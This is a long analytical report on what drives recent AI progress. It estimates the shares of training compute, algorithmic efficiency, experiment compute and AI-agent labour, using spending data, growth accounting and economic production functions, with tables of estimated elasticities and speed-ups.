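
### How research budgets divide

Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million (10%) went to final training runs. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, basic research, artificial training data and models that were never released.

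OpenAI might have been unusual, so *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they sold shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run by dividing the number of operations it used by the number a chip completes in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent per chip. For example, a run of 10^24 operations on chips working at a quarter of their top speed takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million at $2 an hour.

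| Developer | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model whose cost is very uncertain. A follower might also need fewer experiments because it can copy what worked for the leaders, but Z.ai's share gives little support to this. The shares measure spending, and chips often sit idle between experiments or after failed ones, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending.

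Outsiders mostly estimate the compute used in final training runs, which is a small part of spending on research compute. If OpenAI had kept its final runs at $500 million and doubled its other research compute to $9 billion, estimates of the training compute of its released models would not have changed, although its research compute budget would have almost doubled.

A company's experiment compute can grow at a different rate from its total compute, because customers use the same chips. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Half of that is $8 billion, or 1.6 times Epoch's figure for research in 2024. Allowing for cheaper chips, the computing power used for research would have grown about twofold. This rough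 calculation combines two separate estimates, but it suggests that OpenAI's experiment compute grew less than its chips, which grew fourfold.

Cunningham and colleagues say that one of the three biggest gaps in the evidence is how AI companies divide their research spending among people, data, experiment compute and inference. They ask the companies to publish the breakdown.

### When the research budget buys AI labour

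Over six months, OpenAI increased the share of its research compute given to internal coding inference 100-fold, the clearest change in how a company uses its research compute. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement that gave this figure, also reports that the company's internal use of AI agents grew about 22-fold, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

This spending is both an investment and a sign of AI labour. OpenAI could have run experiments on the same chips or rented fewer, so using the chips to run AI agents made sense only if it expected the agents' work to be worth more.

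The share's 100-fold growth is not enough to work out how much AI labour there was. A share grows 100-fold whether it rises from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, but only the second rise would transform a research budget. The two growth figures are also hard to reconcile. If total research compute grew as well, compute for coding inference rose more than 100-fold, while tokens rose only 22-fold. Larger models could explain some of the difference, because they use more compute per token. The figures may also cover different groups of staff. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) found that use in its research department had risen faster than in any other, with the median user producing 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

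OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices customers pay. That is more than $150,000 over 250 working days, which is comparable to a salary. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* says this usage is doubling about every month.

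An agent that runs for eight hours doesn't necessarily do a day's worth of a researcher's work. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and OpenAI's staff gave agents very little high-level planning to do. OpenAI also found that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. It linked this to the use of agents, but noted that its computing power had grown considerably too. Because chips per person and AI help increased together, we can't tell from the number of experiments which one caused the rise.

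At the start of 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly, and until June all the agents together ran for fewer hours than the staff worked. Heavy use of agents therefore came too late to explain faster progress at OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic's timetable may have been different, since it launched Claude Code in February 2025.

### Did any input grow faster before capabilities did?

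Investment surged shortly before the 2024 break. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Capital spending also accelerated. Voronoi's *Big Tech AI Spending Over Time* gives $162 billion for the five cloud companies in 2022 and $448 billion in 2025, a 2.8-fold increase. If spending had grown at its recent rate of 70% a year throughout, it would have risen almost fivefold, so growth must have been much slower at first.

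A chip takes time to affect a released model. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install hardware after delivery. Epoch AI estimates that, because of such delays, only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in use. Researchers then need to run experiments and train a model, and Denain and Wu allow about another quarter between the spending and the release. Chips sold in the middle of 2023 could therefore have improved models released in early or mid-2024, which fits Epoch's estimate that the break came in April 2024.

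But the surge was brief. Since 2024 the computing power added each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year, yet the ECI kept climbing at its faster rate until at least the end of 2025. A single burst of extra training compute should have sped up the rise in scores only temporarily. It is also unclear how many of the new chips reached the companies with the best models. Epoch AI estimates that even at the end of 2025, the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the world's AI compute.

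Extra chips for experiments could have had a longer effect, because a company that runs four times as many experiments may find improvements faster for as long as it keeps running them. This limits what a comparison of growth rates can prove. Steady growth in training compute cannot produce an acceleration by itself, but steady growth in experiment compute can for a time, if the number of experiments rises faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. The 2023 surge could therefore have helped people develop reasoning models sooner, although no public record shows how many of the chips went into that work.

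No second surge appears in the industry's totals before late 2025. US computing power for AI grew by 212% in 2024 and 214% in 2025, according to Korinek and McKelvey, and in their alternative estimate, based on worldwide chip sales, spending growth slows. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new computing power has slowed further since 2024, but these are not statistically significant. The world's total stock of chips has grown faster than the yearly additions to it, but this is an after-effect of 2023. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate.

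The largest AI sites may have started growing faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, with more chips and faster chips contributing equally. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but the two sources define a site differently, which may explain the change. OpenAI's total computing power grew 4.5-fold in 2025, compared with 3.7-fold in 2024, but the uncertainty in Epoch's estimate for the end of 2025 alone means that the 2025 growth could be anywhere from 3.2-fold to 5.7-fold.

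Anthropic may also have had a surge that industry totals don't show. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025. Yet by the end of 2025 Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents, 68% of OpenAI's total. One explanation is that Anthropic added many of its chips late in the year, so they counted fully towards its year-end capacity but only partly towards its 2025 spending. Much of its capacity was at an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana. That site became the world's largest AI data centre in June 2025, with 300,000 H100-equivalents, and had about 500,000 by the end of the year.

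This timing fits the faster progress that METR measured at Anthropic from October 2025. METR was confident that training compute had not caused it, but Anthropic could also have used the new chips for experiments and running AI agents. The evidence is suggestive at best. Anthropic may have paid less per unit of computing power than OpenAI did, which would explain some of the gap without a late surge. The 90% range for Anthropic's capacity is also wide, from 0.84 to 1.72 million.

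A clearer surge came in 2026. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second, and Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion in the third. At the company's long-run growth rate of fourfold a year, spending would have doubled between the first quarter and the third, but it more than tripled. Some of the money went on higher rents, and Anthropic may have paid a large premium for Colossus 1, a data centre it rents from xAI. Most of the surge came after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, so it cannot have started the speed-up. The extra spending could have helped to sustain the speed-up later in the year, and the money for it came partly from customers of Anthropic's existing models.

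## Statistical estimates of the shares of compute and algorithms

Spending records show how much computing power companies bought, but not how much progress it produced. To estimate that, researchers work out how far extra training compute alone would have raised capability scores, then attribute the rest of the increase to algorithmic efficiency. By the central estimates, each accounts for roughly half of recent progress. These estimates rest on strong assumptions, and part of the algorithmic half also depends on spending.

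### Subtracting what compute explains

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave 179 models capability scores using the method behind the ECI. They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k log F + b

C is the model's capability, F is its training compute, and k is how much capability rises with a given increase in compute. The *residual*, b, includes everything else that makes one model better than another.

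Ho and colleagues estimated k, the rise in capability score for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Each generation included several sizes trained with the same methods and data, so the models within it differed in little except compute. The average slope was 0.168. They then subtracted the contribution of compute from the scores of the best models and found that the remainder, b, had risen by 0.297 units a year. To produce the same gain with compute alone, its natural logarithm would have to rise by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 a year, or about sixfold growth in compute. They therefore concluded that the training compute needed for a given capability was falling about sixfold a year.

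In the same figures, the best capability score rose by about 0.55 units a year. Algorithms supplied 0.297 of those units, or 54%. The other 0.25 units match the gain calculated from k if training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, a rate that agrees with the historical trend.

Economists have long used this approach, which they call *growth accounting*. In 1957 Robert Solow took the growth of the US economy, subtracted what additional labour and capital could explain, and attributed the residual to technical change. Moses Abramovitz had already called such a residual a measure of our ignorance, because it contains all unmeasured influences and measurement errors. In AI, the residual contains new model designs, better data, reinforcement learning and any errors in the estimates of compute. Economists can use wages and profits to judge how much labour and capital each contribute, but k has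 no market price, so AI researchers have to estimate it from a few families of models.

The estimate depends heavily on which model family supplies the slope. With the slope from the original LLaMA models, efficiency grows 5-fold a year. With LLaMA 2 it grows 4-fold, and with LLaMA 3.1 it grows 20-fold, because extra compute improved those models less, so more of the progress is attributed to algorithms. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

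The result also depends on which models count as leading. A company can set a capability record with mediocre methods if it spends enough on compute. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the highest b instead of the highest capability, efficiency grew about 9-fold a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

### From growth rates to shares

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Ho and a partly different group, is the source of the best-known older estimate. It found that the compute language models needed to reach a given accuracy at predicting text fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. That figure covers only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that companies have since come to rely on. Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho guessed that efficiency across all stages of training grows about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is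 between 2-fold and 50-fold.

The share due to algorithms is the logarithm of efficiency growth divided by the logarithm of effective compute growth. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the three estimates give these shares:

| Estimate | What it covers | Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Algorithms' share of progress | Training compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 42% | 58% |
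| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark scores of leading models | 6× | 54% | 46% |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, including reinforcement learning | 10× | 60% | 40% |

The highest estimate of the growth rate is more than three times the lowest, but it raises algorithms' share by only 18 percentage points. The uncertainty is still large, since Epoch AI's range of 2- to 50-fold corresponds to a share anywhere from 32% to 72%.

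Algorithms' share of progress also depends on how fast compute grows. *My picture of the present in AI* puts that share at perhaps 60% or 80%. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a 60% share requires efficiency to grow 9.5-fold a year, which is close to Ho's guess, while an 80% share requires 410-fold growth. If compute grows only 1.8-fold a year, 10-fold growth in efficiency is enough for an 80% share. The 80% figure is therefore hard to believe unless training compute has been growing far more slowly than it used to.

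All these estimates come from comparing models that companies happened to build, not from controlled experiments. Ho's 2024 study assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could seriously distort the result, because developers with better methods may also use more compute, which makes it hard for a regression to separate the two effects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whitfill's correction could reduce the total improvement found in the 2024 study by about a factor of ten. Measuring k within one model family at a time, as Ho and colleagues did in 2025, reduces this problem but relies on very few models.

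A simpler check is to compare two models trained with similar amounts of compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that scores much better on a broad knowledge test. The difference implies that efficiency grew 2- to 5-fold a year. Although this comparison covers only one test and one pair of models, it makes it hard to argue that algorithms barely improved.

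### What the method makes of the 2024 speed-up

The shares above describe progress as a whole, not the speed-up. On their capability scale, Ho and colleagues found that the best score rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, it contributed about 0.25 units a year in both periods. On that assumption, the contribution of algorithms rose from 0.10 to 0.44 units a year, so growth in algorithmic efficiency rose from 1.8-fold to 13-fold a year, and the algorithmic share of progress from 28% to 63%.

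This rough calculation assigns the whole speed-up to algorithms because it assumes that compute growth stayed the same. Ho and colleagues' method for finding such breaks also gives false alarms, reporting an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. In this case, other tests and the arrival of reasoning models support the break.

A more serious problem is that the formula includes only training compute, so gains from using more computing power on each answer end up in the residual and are attributed to better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth as much as a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute, but with substantially higher running costs.

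### Catching up with an earlier model

Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly the compute needed to match a level of capability falls after an expensive model first reaches it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that this compute fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with capability scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model.

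Such a line can start from an unusually wasteful model. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the analysis objected that the results depend mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If a developer uses five times as much compute as the best available methods need, the next developer to use those methods appears to have made a fivefold improvement without inventing anything.

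A reply in the same discussion noted that capability levels without these wasteful models still show 16- to 26-fold improvements, so the models can't explain the whole result, though they may explain its upper end.

Even a correct catch-up rate doesn't belong in the table of shares. Followers know that a result is possible, can often read how others achieved it, and can train their models on the output of better ones, so they improve faster than companies at the frontier, which have to find the methods first. The catch-up rate helps predict how soon rivals will match a leading model, but it would exaggerate how much algorithms contribute to new records.

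### Gains that need large amounts of compute

The residual measures the size of the improvement but doesn't identify the inventions behind it. The 2024 study found that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, tried to reproduce that gain by testing the known inventions one at a time.

They began with a small modern Transformer, replaced single components with older versions, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. The components were:

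- activation functions, the simple calculations that let a network learn more than straight-line relationships;
- positional encodings, which represent the order of words;
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range;
- learning-rate schedules, which set how much the model changes at each step of training;
- optimisers, the rules that turn the model's errors into changes.

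Most of these improvements made training less than twice as efficient, and the choice between common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the individual gains, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM design with the Transformer, would give a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for other inventions from earlier research. The estimated gains were about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each word), up to 3-fold for better data, and about 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9-fold gain, these come to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

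The most likely explanation is that some inventions help more as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues ran the experiment that Ho described and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. In the revised paper, the advantage rises from 7.9-fold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. A Transformer without the later improvements scaled about as well as a modern one, so the growing advantage came from the Transformer design itself.

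They found a similar effect in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind researchers used their Chinchilla model to show that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. The two methods give similar results at the small scales of Kaplan's experiments, but the older one wastes more compute as the total increases. Correcting the mistake therefore most helped the companies with the most compute.

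Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, the gains are:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla recipe | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the others included in the total | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

This brings the total within a factor of 6.5 of the 2024 study's figure. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total. With only 10^16 operations of training compute, the total improvement would have been about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would have brought over ten years.

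Much of the progress credited to algorithms happened because companies bought more chips. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that when a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers is trained with ever more compute, its efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% each year, even though the algorithm stays the same. Relative to ordinary Transformers, the same models have a constant twofold efficiency advantage.

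*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) supports the general distinction with separate experiments. It reports that some methods already help small models, while others help only as compute increases.

But Gundlach and colleagues' largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and they extrapolated to compute budgets at least ten thousand times larger than those of their experiments. Small errors in the slopes therefore have large effects on the totals. When they changed the gap between the slopes by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gains, so that conclusion is firmer than the figure of 3,360. They also note that less effort has gone into tuning large LSTMs than Transformers. Better tuning might narrow the gap between the two architectures.

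The 88% also doesn't apply to the progress of the last few years. The leading models of 2023 and later were already Transformers, and Ho and colleagues measured the value of compute on Transformers too, so Transformers' growing advantage over LSTMs can't have inflated their sixfold estimate. Only newer methods, such as mixture-of-experts designs or reinforcement learning, could have the same effect today, if their benefits grow with scale. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this and assumed that efficiency gains were the same at every scale.

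How much this matters depends on how often researchers update their baseline. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that AI companies probably compare new methods with their own recent ones every few months. Compute grows by a limited amount in that time, so little of the measured gain comes from scale. That seems right, though Davidson is guessing at companies' internal practice and asks them to publish the data.

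### Better data and hidden compute

Data may explain more of the residual than new designs do. If efficiency rose 10-fold a year, models would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released in December 2024. Epoch AI finds it hard to see how design changes could account for that, because the two models have fairly similar designs. Their training data differed far more. Developers once trained models on web text with little selection. They now filter it heavily, choose the mixture of subjects, and add large amounts of artificial text aimed at the skills they want.

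In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an early Google language model, while using about 3% of BERT's training compute. Measured by its own training run alone, that is a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency. But DistilBERT could only learn from BERT after BERT had been trained, and the same is true of any model that learns from text written by a larger one. An analyst who counts only the final run therefore credits algorithms with a gain that also depended on the large amount of compute used to train the larger model.

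Ho and colleagues left distilled models out for this reason and still found rapid progress, so distillation can't be the whole explanation. Gains from ordinary web data also seem too small to explain the progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which the efficiency of most older web datasets differed by less than a factor of three, although that study's own carefully filtered dataset was reportedly 10 times as efficient. This comparison is a weak test of the unpublished artificial and specialised data that companies now use.

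Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This is one good reason to attribute recent progress to better data rather than scale, because a method that helps more at larger scales can't produce such an improvement if the scale hardly changes, whereas better data can. Such data costs money, so either investment or invention could still explain the progress.

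### Kaplan's figures and errors in compute

All these calculations depend on how much compute went into each model, which the leading companies rarely disclose. Outsiders guess it from prices, speed, the number of chips and the length of training. For example, Claude Mythos Preview cost five times as much as its predecessor, which led to the guess that it was also five times as large.

In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and argued that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10^26 operations for training. Many used far fewer, so outsiders' estimates of training compute have often been too high.

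Kaplan can see the real figures, so this is the best-informed statement on the question, but he is also an interested party. Several American laws use 10^26 operations as the threshold for regulating a model, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering it to 10^25. An upper limit for "most" models also isn't enough for anyone else to calculate the shares.

Overestimating compute distorts estimated growth rates if the error grows over time. If outsiders overestimate every model's compute threefold, each model looks less efficient than it is, but the growth rates are still correct. Suppose instead that they estimate one model's compute correctly and overestimate that of its successor, released two years later, threefold. They might believe that effective compute grew 27-fold a year, 4.5-fold from compute and 6-fold from algorithms. Compute would actually have grown 2.6-fold a year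 and algorithmic efficiency 10.4-fold, which makes the algorithmic share 71% rather than 54%.

Leaving out some compute has the opposite effect. Suppose reinforcement learning grows from 1% of a company's training compute to half of it in two years, while outsiders count only pretraining. They again estimate that compute grew 4.5-fold a year, but it actually grew 6.3-fold. In that case, efficiency grew 4.3-fold a year and the algorithmic share was 44%. Both errors are plausible for models released since 2024, and they could partly cancel out.

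Spending on compute may still have mattered a lot even if algorithms dominated, as Kaplan claims. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, artificial data and reinforcement learning. In this view, only the total compute for a single training run has become a poor guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent about 10% of its research compute budget on final training runs is consistent with this.

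### Who or what improved the algorithms

Pretraining loss helps show what makes up the residual without an estimate of compute. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had practically the same loss, and o3's was only slightly lower. Yet 机器之心 reports AECI scores of 127, 142.5 and 149 for the three models, so almost all of the 22-point gain came after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's figures imply that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other later training stages.

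Pretraining then sped up as well. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain et al., 2026) analysed OpenAI's losses on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) puts METR's range for the speedup in loss improvement at 4 to 10 times and reports that capability scores did not speed up nearly as much. OpenAI has said the sample is small, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

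AI agents were good enough to help with research by the time of this break, so they may have contributed to it. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that once it solved its problems, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once, using computing power that was already available. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the company's model of about March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. The timing fits, but gw presents this as the explanation that others need to rule out, not as an established fact.

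OpenAI's own account is similar. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. According to the same footnote, AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. OpenAI did not quantify either part, and no analysis of losses, compute and capability scores could do so.

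Because of how the method defines its terms, it cannot show what led to a new technique. If a technique halves the compute that a model needs, b rises by 0.693 × k, whether a researcher thought of it alone, found it after the company doubled the chips available for experiments, or approved it after an AI agent had tried a thousand variants. Researchers could not tell these cases apart even with perfect figures for training compute. They would also need data on the people, experiment compute and AI labour that went into finding the technique, and an estimate of how much each contributes.

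## Economic models of how researchers, computing power and AI combine

To estimate how much people, chips and AI each contribute to better algorithms, economists need a *production function*, an equation that gives the output for any combination of inputs. They can use it to calculate, for example, how much faster algorithms would improve if AI made every researcher four times as productive. The answers depend on a few elasticities that nobody has measured well. But over most of the plausible range of those elasticities, AI would have to help researchers enormously to double the pace of AI progress by itself.

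### Why a single boost wears off

Most models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. With research effort as the input and a constant to set the units, it reads:

Ȧ = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

- A is algorithmic efficiency, and Ȧ ("A-dot") is the amount by which it rises per unit of time.
- R is research effort.
- δ is a constant that sets the units.
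- λ is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to research effort. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that twice the effort brings less than twice the improvement.
- β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort always raises efficiency by the same percentage. If β is above 0, that percentage shrinks as efficiency rises.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

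g = δ R^λ / A^β

If research effort stays the same, A keeps rising and its growth rate falls. To keep growth steady, R^λ must rise as fast as A^β. In the long run, the logarithm of efficiency therefore grows λ/β times as fast as the logarithm of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the *return to research*. They put it at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

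If λ and β were both 1 and a company stopped adding staff and chips, its algorithmic efficiency would rise 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have likewise needed ever more research effort to keep progress steady.

Suppose research effort keeps tripling every year, and a new AI tool also doubles it overnight. Algorithms at first improve twice as fast as before. After six months they improve 1.4 times as fast, after one year 1.2 times, and after two years 1.06 times. The company's lead over where it would have been without the tool levels off at about seven and a half months.

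The speedup from a large one-time purchase of chips for experiments would fade in the same way. A permanent speedup requires research effort to *grow* faster than before, not just reach a higher level. Steadily improving AI agents could make it do so, and so could a budget whose growth rate keeps rising.

### Why uplift does not pass through in full

Research effort itself combines labour and experiment compute. The simplest way to model this is a *Cobb–Douglas* function, in which each input has a constant elasticity:

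R = L^a E^(1−a)

E is experiment compute. L is *effective labour*, the work that researchers do with AI's help, measured as the number of unaided researchers needed to do the same work. The exponent a is the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour.

The value of a is hard to observe, but it can be roughly estimated from budgets. A company that wants the most research for its money will spend until an extra dollar on staff adds as much research as an extra dollar on chips. If it spends twice as much on chips as on staff, 1% more chips costs twice as much as 1% more staff, so it must also add twice as much research. Each input's elasticity therefore equals its share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests a value of a near 0.35.

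At that value, a 4-fold increase in labour productivity speeds up algorithmic progress 1.6-fold (4^0.35), and a 1.6-fold increase speeds it up only 1.2-fold. These are the initial gains, before ideas get harder to find, and they assume no duplication of work. With the exponent of 0.55 in METR's note on researcher uplift, a 4-fold increase would give a 2.1-fold speed-up. Budget shares are only a rough guide because they reflect companies' beliefs about the value of staff and chips, and those beliefs could be wrong.

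Some of the gain is lost even earlier, within a researcher's own job. In the same note, Thomas Kwa of METR considers Anthropic's report that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, Kwa's simplest model gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8-fold.

That result hardly depends on whether coding can replace other research work. If it can't, because researchers also need time to think and interpret results, they would have moved time away from coding. Producing 8 times as much code in less time would have required AI to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. The freed time would have raised their other output, so the uplift would still be about 2.8-fold. However, the model assumes that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line written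 by hand, which may greatly overstate the value of AI-written code.

Even with that assumption, most of the increase in code output doesn't carry through to AI progress. Eight times as much code makes researchers 2.8 times as productive, which at an elasticity of 0.35 makes algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast. If algorithms supply 54% of AI progress (the central statistical estimate) and training compute keeps growing as before, overall AI progress becomes about 1.24 times as fast.

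### How much AI labour would double the pace?

The same calculation can be run in reverse to find the effective labour needed to double the pace of progress. If training compute still supplies 46% of the old pace, algorithms have to supply 154% instead of 54%, which means improving about 2.85 times as fast. At an elasticity of 0.35, that takes 2.85^(1/0.35), or about 20 times the effective labour.

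| Elasticity of research effort with respect to labour | Pace of all AI progress if effective labour rises 4-fold | Effective labour needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.3× | 20× |
| 0.5 | 1.5× | 8× |
| 0.55 | 1.6× | 7× |

Staff at AI companies have reported uplifts of about fourfold at most, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A fourfold uplift would not double the pace of AI progress at any elasticity in the table. Even if algorithms supplied 72% of progress, the top of the range implied by Epoch AI's estimates, doubling the pace would take 12 times the effective labour at an elasticity of 0.35.

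Anthropic's capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to METR, although the earlier period may have been unusually slow. AI labour alone could explain this acceleration only if effective labour had risen about 16-fold, assuming an elasticity of 0.35, or 7-fold, assuming 0.5. Unless AI helps far more than staff say, something else probably contributed, such as more computing power for experiments or a productive line of human research.

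### Separate gains do not add up

Suppose that AI raises effective labour fourfold, while investment doubles experiment compute. With elasticities of 0.35 for labour and 0.65 for compute, AI alone would make algorithms improve 62% faster, and the added compute alone would make them improve 57% faster. Together they make algorithms improve 1.62 × 1.57 = 2.55 times as fast, a gain of 155%. The separate gains add up to 119%. The other 36 percentage points arise because both inputs rose, and researchers with better tools get more out of each added chip.

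The equation does not determine how to divide those 36 points between AI and compute. If an analyst adds AI first and compute second, AI accounts for 62 of the 155 points, or 40% of the gain. In the opposite order, it accounts for 98, or 63%. Dividing the gain using logarithms gives AI 52%, but that split is also a convention.

Kwa gives a more extreme example, in which uplift reaches 3.5-fold, enough by itself to double the pace of research and development. If Anthropic's compute had risen eightfold by then, the actual pace would be 5.1 times as high. A company can therefore truthfully report that AI has no more than doubled its pace even though its research has sped up far more.

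### Can AI labour replace experiment compute?

The Cobb–Douglas function assumes a particular answer to this question. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If σ is 2 and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a company that minimises costs will use 2% more chips per researcher. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the output. A more general equation allows any value:

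R = [a L^ρ + (1−a) E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

In the Cobb–Douglas case, σ is 1. The table repeats the previous example for three values of σ, with effective labour again rising fourfold and experiment compute doubling. The lowest and highest values are close to economists' two estimates for AI companies.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain from AI labour alone | Gain from experiment compute alone | Gain from both |
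|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 62% | 57% | 155% |
| 2.58 | 87% | 62% | 164% |

If σ is 2.58, the separate gains nearly add up to the joint gain, so it is reasonable to ask how much of a speed-up came from each. If σ is 0, removing either AI labour or the added compute would remove the whole gain, so AI and investment would each be responsible for all of it. We could not then divide the credit between them with any amount of data.

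The two estimates come from Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-year observations. As chips became cheaper relative to staff, compute per employee rose more than proportionally. This implies a σ of 2.58, which suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

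For the other estimate, Whitfill and Wu measured compute by how many experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of the largest models. The leading models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as would be expected if researchers could not replace these experiments. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for perfect complements.

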